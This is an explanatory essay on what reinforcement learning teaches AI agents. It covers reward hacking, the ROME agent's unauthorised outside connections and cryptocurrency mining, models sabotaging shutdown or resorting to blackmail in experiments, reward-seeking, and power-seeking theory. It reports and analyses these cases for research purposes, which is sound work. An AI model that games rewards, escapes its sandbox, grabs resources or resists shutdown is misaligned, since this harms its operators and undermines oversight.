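Training can also enable a model to solve a problem it had effectively no chance of solving before, only by strengthening steps it could already sometimes perform. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It will produce the complete solution about once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for any experiment to detect. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will produce the complete solution in about 35% of attempts.

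Two studies from 2025 suggest that something like this happens. In *ProRL*, researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, repeatedly resetting the reference model used to keep the model from drifting too far. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it made. The gain depended on the task and the length of training, so shorter runs could easily miss it.

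In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues controlled what a model knew beforehand by making up functions that transform strings of letters and teaching it to apply each one. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to do this for pairs it hadn't practised and for chains of more than two functions. Its skill at combining functions carried over to a different task when it already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to imitate correct solutions from the same data brought none of these gains.

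The model can't have remembered the functions from its original training data, because they were invented. This is the cleanest evidence that reward can teach a new ability. The ability is narrow, however. The general idea of feeding one result into the next appears throughout human writing about mathematics and programming, and the designers built the tasks so that combining functions was the way to succeed.

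### Which part of the model improved?

Reinforcement learning has raised accuracy by as much as 32 percentage points in language models that search for information to answer questions, but a higher score doesn't show which of a model's skills produced it. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) separates these skills.

The method divides the work into four roles: reasoning between steps, deciding whether to search again or answer, writing the search queries, and extracting the final answer. The trained model plays some of the roles and the model from before training plays the rest, within a single attempt and with real searches. There are $2^4 = 16$ ways to divide the roles. If $v(S)$ is the accuracy when the trained model plays the set of roles *S*, then role *i* gets the credit

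$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(3-|S|)!}{4!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *N* is the set of all four roles and $|S|$ is the number of roles in *S*. This is the *Shapley value*, a standard way to share out a joint gain. It averages how much accuracy rises when the trained model takes over the role, across every order in which it could take over all four.

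Writing queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In larger models, and in those that already gave well-formed answers, much of the gain came from extracting the final answer. In smaller base models, more of it came from reasoning and the decision to search improving together. A model's abilities before training, such as giving valid answers, also strongly affected where the gain came from.

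Little of these agents' improvement came from better queries, even though they might appear to have learned to be better researchers. Answers earn credit only if they exactly match the expected wording, so some of the improvement from extracting answers may come from giving a name or date in the right form. Selvendran studied only two model families on two question sets, and the relative contributions of querying and extraction may differ for agents that research for hours.

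As of late 2026, both sides of the dispute have good evidence for part of their case. Reinforcement learning often makes existing habits more frequent, and it can combine known skills into ones that the model couldn't previously use. But the reasoning habits in these studies are all familiar from human writing, and nothing here is comparable to AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences. Training language models against each other in simple games has also produced mainly well-known habits so far.

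### When passing the test is not doing the task

Agents that use tools have more ways to earn an outcome reward than models that only write an answer. They can read files, install software and run programs, and a task may take dozens of steps. Developers often score the whole attempt by running tests at the end.

In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a nine-billion-parameter model a single reward for the outcome of each attempt at fixing a software bug. After training on 6,000 examples, the model solved 56.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, up from 41.8%. With a similar reward, Ivison and colleagues raised the same model's score on a set of command-line tasks from 20.5% to 29.6%. Their model wrote more as its performance improved over the first 150 training steps, much as R1-Zero had. The training tasks also mattered, because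 models trained on some of the easier or less varied collections took fewer steps per task as training went on.

An agent can pass a test without doing what the designer wanted. Before training their model, Ivison and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol inspect the tasks they had generated. It flagged 76.4% for tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and 10.9% for leaving the answer in the files the agent started with. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol repair the tasks and dropped those it couldn't fix.

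An automated judge produced these percentages, which measure opportunities to cheat rather than actual cheating. Still, the leaked answers would make *multi-step reward hacking* easy to learn. This is reward hacking that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. A model earns nothing for looking around the file system or for copying the wrong thing into its answer, but it earns the full reward if it finds the leaked answer and copies that.

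Language model agents have used strategies of their own in tests. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that some agents working on SWE-bench Verified had searched a project's stored history and found the official fix there. Outcome rewards may not have caused this, since programmers often consult a project's history and a model could have learned the habit from their writing. The search is a hack only because the benchmark was supposed to measure whether the agent could work out the fix itself.

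An experiment with *auditing agents*, language models that question another model to uncover undesirable behaviour, shows more clearly what reward contributes. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 for this task with different rewards.

| Reward | What the auditor learned |
|---|---|
| A score for how concerning its findings looked | Pressing the other model for confessions, or failing outright |
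| A yes-or-no reward on models with planted behaviour | Aggressive and manipulative questioning |
| A judge's comparison of two investigations, with harmless models mixed in | Controlled experiments that varied one situation after another |

Rosu and Wang describe the first two as reward hacking, in which the auditor manufactured alarming findings or stated conclusions it hadn't established. The third version scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and hardly ever accused a harmless model.

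All three auditors started from the same model, so their different strategies must come mostly from how Rosu and Wang trained them. The last version changed both the reward and the mix of models to audit, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reward. A judge comparing whole investigations may also directly favor careful experiments. If so, that strategy is less surprising than the manipulative questioning, which the designers certainly never meant to reward.

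### ROME's network connections and cryptocurrency mining

The most widely discussed case of an agent doing something unrequested during training comes from Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an open-source agent that learned from over a million recorded attempts at tasks, mostly in programming. Its developers started with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and trained it in several stages, ending with reinforcement learning. Each attempt ran inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems.

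One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network, but the violations recurred across several runs, with no clear pattern in time. When they compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They also saw in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

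In one instance, the agent opened an unauthorised remote-access connection from a server to an address outside the company. The developers also report that it used some of their graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in any prompt or necessary for the tasks.

These observations are fairly strong evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic. *Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". This description adds two claims, that the behaviour was instrumental and that reinforcement learning produced it, and the published account does not support either very well.

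Mining is hard to see as an instrumental step, because money would not help an agent pass a programming test and the processors used for mining belonged to the training system. An outside connection might help with some tasks, for example by letting the agent get missing software, but the developers say the tasks didn't require one. They don't report whether episodes with these actions earned more reward than episodes without them.

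The account of the incident doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the behavior, because it gives no counts and no comparison with the model before that training. If the earlier model did the same things equally often, reinforcement learning can't have created them. The model could have learned them from its original training text, which may have contained many examples of people misusing servers in this way. The agent may also have run harmful code that somebody else had written, since the developers collected material from more than 20,000 software repositories. The developers' description of the logs shows that the agent used the tools on its own initiative, but not who wrote the code it ran.

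Reinforcement learning could still have contributed without rewarding mining itself. If the agent passed an episode's tests, training would tend to strengthen everything it did in that episode, including irrelevant actions. An agent that learned to use tools more freely would also have more opportunities to do harm with them. Both explanations are plausible, but on the evidence published so far, ROME is better described as an agent that did dangerous things during training than as one that learned to acquire resources because doing so was rewarded.

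The developers then created training data with security problems hidden in ordinary tasks, along with examples of agents handling them safely.

### Restrictions as obstacles

An agent that meets a restriction may work around it instead of stopping. The link to outcome rewards is more obvious here than in the case of cryptocurrency mining. An agent that gives up at the first error message will rarely complete a long task, so training on completed tasks should reward persistence. A missing program and a rule against using a certain service can look much the same to the agent, because both stand in the way of the result. If the reward depends only on the result, the agent receives as much for getting around the rule as for getting around the missing program.

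That argument gives a reason why such training could produce this behaviour, but it is not evidence that it does. Human text also contains much advice on getting around restrictions, so a model might do this without any outcome reward. To find the cause in a particular model, researchers would have to track the behaviour through training and see what made it more frequent.

### Measuring why a trait becomes more common

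Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *trait selection decomposition*. This formal framework measures the pressures that make a trait, such as checking an answer or ignoring a restriction, more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. They hope that measurements will settle arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and that knowing which pressure produces an unwanted trait will let developers address its cause.

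The central idea of selection can be worked out from the replicator equation given earlier. (What follows is the textbook version, known in biology as a form of the Price equation, and not the decomposition itself.) Let *p* be the share of responses that have the trait. Assume for now that there is no spillover, so the push on each response is its reward minus the average. Adding up the changes over all responses with the trait gives

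$$\Delta p \approx \eta\,p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the two terms in brackets are the average rewards of responses with and without the trait.

Even a very useful habit spreads slowly while it is rare. Suppose a model checks its work in four of 16 answers. Three of those four are correct, and so are three of the other 12. The average reward is 0.75 with checking and 0.25 without, so checking becomes more common at a rate of $0.25 \times 0.75 \times 0.5 \approx 0.094$ times the step size. If only one answer in a thousand included a check and the difference in reward were the same, the rate would be nearly 190 times lower.

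Training can reinforce a trait that doesn't improve the reward, as long as the trait tends to occur in successful attempts. If the model checks its work mainly on attempts that are already going well, checking will become more common even if it never corrects a mistake. The turn in a circle before building a shelter averaged out because it was unrelated to surviving the night.

Through spillover, a trait can also become more common on one task because training rewarded something similar on another. Developers looking for the cause of a behaviour may therefore find that the episodes in which it appears are not the ones that strengthened it.

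These distinctions suggest how one could investigate a case like ROME's.

| Possible reason for the unauthorised connections | What the training records or a further experiment should show |
|---|---|
| The model made them before reinforcement learning | About the same frequency at the start and the end |
| They helped the agent earn reward | Higher reward in episodes with them, and lower reward if the agent cannot make them |
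| They happened to accompany success | Higher reward in episodes with them, but no loss if the agent cannot make them |
| Training rewarded similar actions elsewhere | A rise without higher reward in the same episodes, and no rise if the other tasks are left out |

More than one of these could be true. The first two comparisons need only counts and rewards from ordinary training records, but the experiments with blocked actions or fewer tasks would require new runs, which are expensive for a large model. For very rare behaviours, the difference in reward can only be estimated roughly, because there are only a handful of episodes to compare.

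Researchers have taken particular interest in *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on that. It raises, for language models, the question of whether trained agents aim at reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* distinguishes it from long-term scheming because a reward-seeker seeks only the reward for what it is currently doing and shares no goal with other copies of itself.

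Working out what the grader rewards could help with every kind of training task, so training could reinforce it more broadly than a habit that suits only one kind. *Physics of RL* turns this reasoning into a toy model. In the model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it is very improbable at the start, provided that the training tasks are varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. The model shows that the hypothesis is coherent, but real training may not meet the model's assumptions.

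Apollo Research and OpenAI had already looked for this trait in real models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning and fine-tuned each on invented documents describing what the model's grader favors and what another authority, such as the user or the law, favors. They then tracked which of the two the model tried to satisfy as reinforcement learning progressed.

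vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its training on checkable answers. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or too narrow a range of tasks, for the trait to spread. Or the original effect may depend on something particular to the models in which Apollo Research and OpenAI found it.

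## Can one predict which unrewarded strategies a reward will produce?

Trait selection decomposition explains why a habit spreads during training. A designer would rather know before training, from the reward and the environment alone, what an agent is likely to learn. The best-known proposal is that some strategies help with almost any goal, so one can expect them without studying the reward.

### Different goals, the same means

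Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, resist changes to their goals, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea the form that most later writers use. His thesis of *instrumental convergence* is that certain means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, staying operational helps a robot fetch coffee and do nearly anything else one might ask of it. In terms of reward, a convergent means is a step that is instrumental under most rewards, not only the one the designer chose.

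Bostrom's thesis combines the claim that something would be useful to have with the claim that it is rational to pursue it. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) distinguishes the two. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the risk of failure. Likewise, the shelter in the earlier example always improves the odds of surviving the night, but it isn't worth building if it takes too long. Predicting behaviour requires the claim about pursuit, which is harder to establish.

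### A hub with two ends

Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to end state A, and the right path leads to a hub from which the agent can go to end state B or C. The agent stays in whichever end state it reaches. The three end states get independent random rewards from the same continuous distribution, and delay doesn't matter, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Going left is best only if A has the highest reward, so going right is best two times in three.

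Counting gives the same answer. There are six ways to assign any three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 5, to the three ends. A gets the 5 in two of them, and the 5 lies behind the hub in the other four. With *n* ends behind the hub, the hub is better in *n*/(*n* + 1) of cases.

Delay weakens the effect. Let the rewards be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, let the hub itself pay nothing, and let B and C lie *k* steps further away than A. The hub is then better with probability

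$$\Pr\big(r_A < \gamma^k \max(r_B, r_C)\big) = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\gamma^k$$

since the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3, and a uniform reward falls below any threshold between 0 and 1 with a probability equal to the threshold. At a discount factor of 0.99, the hub wins about 60% of the time if it costs ten extra steps, and less than half the time if it costs 29 or more.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general results of this kind. They define the power of a state *s* as

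$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest return the agent could expect from *s* under the reward function *R*, and the average is over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power is thus roughly the reward per step that an agent could get from here on if someone handed it a random goal. With uniform rewards, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and a state from which it can stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3. (This 2/3 is an average reward, and not the probability that the hub wins.)

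The theorems concern "most" reward functions, counted as in the six assignments above. Swapping the rewards of any reward function among the states in every possible way gives a set of reward functions. If the options available after one action include a copy of those available after another, at least as many functions in the set favour the first action as favour the second. For this to hold at every discount factor, the copy must also match in timing, which is a demanding condition. A second theorem drops that condition for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited run, where delays make no difference. Both theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and an optimal policy.

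### Death as a state with no exits

In this framework, death is an end state that the agent can never leave. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game enters a permanent "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. If death were one of 1,000 possible end states with random rewards, it would be the best one only one time in 1,000. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward would tend to avoid dying immediately in Pac-Man, even though most of the reward functions they consider look nothing like the game's score. Designers often model an agent's shutdown in the same way, so most of these reward functions also favour avoiding shutdown.

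The result doesn't extend to every state in which an agent could remain forever. A robot could idle in the middle of a room, and the theorem implies only that it will tend not to settle on that spot, though it may still cross it. The best route also doesn't always pass through the states with the most power, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power is a detour under most reward functions. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

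### Trained agents and chosen rewards

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that training rarely produces an optimal policy in a complicated environment. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore extends some of the results to policies whose return is within a small amount ε of the best. In the hub example, with uniform rewards and ε = 0.1, the hub is better by more than 0.1 in about 57% of cases, and A is better by that margin in about 24%. The hub keeps its advantage, but the prediction is less definite because either choice is good enough in the remaining 19%.

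This answers the objection only for agents that come close to the best return. An agent that has never discovered what lies behind the hub may fall far short of that return, and the earlier cases of failed exploration show how easily this happens. Turner also argued in 2022 that trained agents need not aim at reward. If that is right, the theorems show which behaviour a reward favours but not whether training will find it.

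A second problem is that designers don't pick rewards at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. A crime would rank first in three quarters of the possible arrangements of the values he puts on these four outcomes. But this doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and capacity to learn, not from a random shuffle.

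*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) offers a partial reply. It holds fixed the rewards that the agent met in training, shuffles only those for situations it has not met, and shows that an agent facing shutdown in a new situation will probably avoid it. Shuffling only those rewards is more realistic, since training does leave an agent's behaviour in new situations open. But the proof assumes that the agent has learned a goal, which could be any goal compatible with training. In the experiments on goal misgeneralisation, agents in new situations pursued things that had accompanied reward in training, so what they pursued was far from random.

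Thorstad's other main objection is to counting states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states (such as counting sheep) that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do by staying active, and the theorem now favours going there. One could apparently make shutdown attractive by giving it more states. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, but then it is unclear why the number of states outside shutdown should matter either.

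The same thing happens at the fork. If A is really three slightly different ends with independent rewards, the hub is the better choice only two times in five. The forecast therefore depends on which differences affect the agent's reward, which one can't know without knowing something about the reward. Thorstad's objection doesn't refute the mathematics, but it greatly reduces what one can predict from the mathematics alone.

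### Random desires and Russian roulette

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. He proves that such an agent, given a single choice between two options, is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options or a series of choices, he finds that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources.

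The third bias is the one in the hub example. In Gallow's version, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Most possible desires would lead the agent to wait, because today's prize is only one of many.

But keeping more options open can mean risking death. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Suppose there are at most ten rounds, and the agent is equally likely to adopt any plan and stick to it. It can stop before any of the ten rounds or never stop, which makes eleven plans. Only one of them involves no roulette, so the agent has about a 91% chance of playing at least once. This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' theorems, which also concern options. Staying alive keeps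 the most options open in Pac-Man, but the safe choice in Gallow's game closes them.

Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic difficulty that arguments for convergence need an account of what it means for an act to "promote" a goal.

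Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He drops the assumption of a discounted sum of rewards and works with decision trees in which the agent cares about final outcomes. Power is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting, but it often fails to rank an agent's options. For example, if one path leads to a choice between A and B and the other to a choice between C and D, an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can't say which path gives it more power. Tarsney thinks the thesis is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because an option that lets the agent bring about any outcome is at least as good as the others, whatever the agent wants.

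Agents that seek power may differ in how strongly they pursue it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because states may also care somewhat about people in other countries. Thorstad similarly argues that catastrophe requires agents to want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it, and that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish that they would.

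### When nothing is left to earn

Crafter is a practical counterexample to the idea that agents will generally try to survive. A player that has unlocked every achievement still has many options, but none leads to much reward, and hunger and thirst will soon reduce its reward. In the fork example, this is like a reward of 0 at A and negative rewards at B and C. This fits the earlier cases in which agents trained on the standard reward tended to end their episodes early, until Naderi and colleagues and Park and colleagues added a penalty for dying.

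This doesn't refute the theorems, which allow for a minority of rewards that favour an early end. But it shows that an ordinary reward chosen by a sensible designer can belong to that minority, and that it can favour survival at the start of an episode and only later favour ending it. Ji and colleagues trained agents to maximise empowerment, and these did learn to dodge and kill enemies, but their training directly rewarded them for having options.

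One could have predicted the change in Crafter by working out what the player still had to gain and lose at each stage. This depends on knowing the reward rule, the discount factor and the rules of the game, and much less on general theory.

### Do language models resist shutdown?

Researchers have recently run several tests for convergent strategies in language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which models were working through a series of maths problems when they were told to shut themselves down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, sometimes after being explicitly told not to. In another test, models played chess against a powerful program and occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when told in the prompt that they couldn't win by normal play.

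Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown test, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs under certain prompts. The rate depended heavily on the wording. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, repeated the original set-up and found that the resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task. In that version of the test, at least, the models seem to have been resolving a conflict between two instructions rather than protecting themselves.

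*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews such experiments and attributes the behaviour to the pursuit of a goal by a system with tools and awareness of its situation, rather than to a survival instinct. An Anthropic experiment suggests that this explanation is incomplete. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email, from which they could learn that a newer model would replace them and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Many models resorted to blackmail. They did so noticeably less often after reading that the replacement would pursue the same goal, as one would expect if survival were only a means to that goal. But the rate stayed well above zero, even though the goal no longer depended on the model's survival. In the remaining cases, the models could have been imitating stories about threatened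 machines.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid relying on single staged scenarios by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. This approach is promising because a model that judges the same case differently when its own replacement is at stake has a bias that an ambiguous instruction can't explain.

None of these tests varies the reward, so they can't show that training on outcomes produced the behaviour. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) comes closer by comparing models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on human preferences. It reports signs of convergence, including a model that tried to copy itself after receiving the task of making money. But the two groups differ in much more than their rewards. A better test would give the shutdown task to versions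 of one model from before and after its training on outcome rewards. To study reward-seeking, vigji compared such versions of Olmo 3.

### Is reward enough?

Instrumental convergence concerns a short list of strategies. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) made a much broader prediction in *Reward is enough*. They proposed that maximising a simple reward in a sufficiently rich environment is enough to produce most of the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, memory, social skills and language. For example, a squirrel trying to find as much food as possible needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. They argued that nobody has to specify these abilities separately, because each one helps the squirrel get food.

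Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi from the results of games alone and developed a grasp of openings, tactics and strategy. Hide-and-seek also fits the hypothesis. But they do not guarantee how much experience an agent would need, which limits prediction because an ability may be useful for earning reward and still take longer to emerge than is practical to train, like the laser crossings that agents never learned in four million steps. They also do not specify what counts as a rich enough environment.

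Critics have also questioned whether a single number can express what we want. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew et al., 2022) argues that agents with several aims, such as finding food and avoiding predators, do better with a separate reward for each. Combining the rewards into one number fixes the trade-off in advance, so an agent can't easily adapt when priorities change, and the paper considers this a safety risk.

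Abel and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks can't be captured by the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Suppose we want an agent on a grid to keep moving in one direction, and don't mind which. If always going left and always going right both earn the highest possible return from every square, then left and right are both optimal moves on every square. A policy that goes left on some squares and right on others then earns the same return, though it fails the task. Adding the agent's past moves to the state solves this problem, so the result applies only to simple rewards under a given description of the world.

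*Reward is enough* is hard to test as a forecast on today's strongest systems, because language models learn most of these abilities from human text before they receive any reward. It can explain why an ability was useful after the ability has appeared, but it doesn't predict which ability will come next, or whether the agent will acquire it as intended or by exploiting an error.

### Sudden changes of strategy

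A designer might instead train small agents, watch what they do, and extrapolate. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports a serious obstacle to this. Pan and colleagues trained agents of varying ability in four environments, with nine rewards that each differed somewhat from what the designer wanted. More capable agents often earned more of the reward they trained on while doing worse by the designer's true measure. In some cases the decline was abrupt, with the agent switching to a qualitatively different strategy past a certain level of ability. Pan and colleagues call this switch a *phase transition*.

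One environment simulates cars merging onto a motorway, where the agent controls some of the cars. The designer wants short journeys, but the reward is the average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars smoothly. Larger ones learned to keep their cars stationary on the slip road, which let the other cars drive faster. This raised the average speed but made the average journey much longer, because the stationary cars never arrived.

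Gradual improvement in an agent's skill can suddenly change which strategy is best. Suppose an agent can earn a return of 5 by doing the task as intended, or attempt an exploit that returns 10 with probability *q* and otherwise nothing. The intended method is better as long as *q* is below 0.5. As the agent becomes more skilled and *q* rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the best expected return rises only from 5 to 5.5, but the best strategy switches from the intended method to the exploit. If each attempt at the exploit is worth −10 to the designer, the designer's result drops from 5 to −10 when the agent switches, while the training reward barely changes.

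Exploration can cause a similar jump. In hide-and-seek, box surfing appeared only after a long period without any new kind of strategy, so a designer who stopped training earlier would not have seen it.

### Can small tests foretell the change?

Over-optimisation can also be gradual. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against an imperfect reward model and scored them with a second one that stood in for the true preferences. The second model's score first rose and then fell as training moved the language model further from where it started. Simple curves described both phases well, and their parameters changed smoothly with the size of the imperfect reward model. One could therefore use small experiments to estimate roughly when further training would start to do harm. These results may differ from Pan and colleagues'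 because the models wrote short answers and had no separate, much better-rewarded strategy to discover.

Some apparent jumps also come from how researchers measure performance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that an ability can seem to appear suddenly when a test credits only perfect answers, even though scores rise steadily when the test gives partial credit. This explains jumps in abilities better than changes in strategy. In the calculation above, the change in behaviour is real even though *q* rises smoothly.

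However, the calculation suggests measuring *q*, which a designer can estimate by making the agent attempt the exploit before the agent comes to prefer it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) did something comparable for abilities. Fine-tuning a small model on a task makes the ability appear earlier, at a point that shifts predictably with the amount of fine-tuning data. This sometimes made it possible to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing would have the ability without fine-tuning. That range is useful but modest compared with Crafter, where some stages were separated by hundredfold increases in the amount of practice.

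For reinforcement learning itself, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri and colleagues, 2025) fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of language models' training and accurately predicted the later scores of a run that used 100,000 hours of processor time. But a predictable score doesn't imply predictable behaviour. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, the reward kept improving throughout the change of strategy.

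Rare behaviours are a partial exception. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a sample of queries to estimate how often a model would do something undesirable across a set up to a thousand times larger. Their method extrapolates from the sampled queries most likely to elicit the behaviour. It applies to an existing model, so it could reveal an exploit that the model occasionally attempts, but not one that further training would introduce.

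All these forecasts also require someone to have identified the behaviour first. Researchers can fine-tune a small agent to attempt a known exploit and track its success, but they could not have done this for box surfing without first noticing the simulator quirk that makes it possible. Searching the environment for such quirks before training may therefore be a better way to predict an agent's strategies than extrapolating from weaker agents.

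## How should an objective be written for an agent that finds its own means?

Pan and colleagues rewarded average speed in their traffic simulation, and the more capable agents parked their cars on the slip road. The reward specified an outcome and left the means to the agent. A designer could reward the means as well, but an agent can collect every extra reward without doing the job. Most proposals for solving this problem either make the extra rewards harmless or change which rewards can influence which actions.

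### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that can barely stay upright will hardly ever reach a distant goal by chance, so in their first experiments they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal. Adding rewards along the way to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*.

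The agent received a reward for approaching the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short row of positions with a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. Each trip forward and back then earns 1, so without discounting or a time limit the agent can repeat it forever and earn more than it would by reaching the goal.

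Discounting might hide the fault. With a discount factor of 0.99 and three moves before the one that reaches the goal, going straight there is worth about 103, and going back and forth forever is worth about 51. But if the reward for reaching the goal were only 40, the straight route would be worth about 45, and the loop would again be worth more. The designer would have to set the sizes of all the rewards correctly for every situation the agent can reach.

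### A bonus that cancels out

The obvious repair is to charge the agent for going back as much as it earns for going forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out the general form. The designer gives every state *s* a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number that expresses how promising the state seems. When an action takes the agent from *s* to a new state *s′*, it receives the bonus

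$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the ordinary reward. Over an episode of *T* steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent has no say in where it starts, so every policy gets the same total bonus from a given start, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

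In Klassen's row, the potentials could be 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting, a move forward then earns a bonus of 3 and a move back loses 3. Going forward and back gives a total reward of -2, as it did before the designer added the bonuses.

The same result holds action by action. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(S')$ inside it, gives

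$$q_*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R + \gamma\Phi(S') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(q_*(S',a') - \Phi(S')\big)\Big]$$

where *S′* is the next state. This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with every value lowered by the potential of the state. All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so their ranking does not change. The identity also holds for policies that are not the best, which means that a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is nearly optimal under the original one too.

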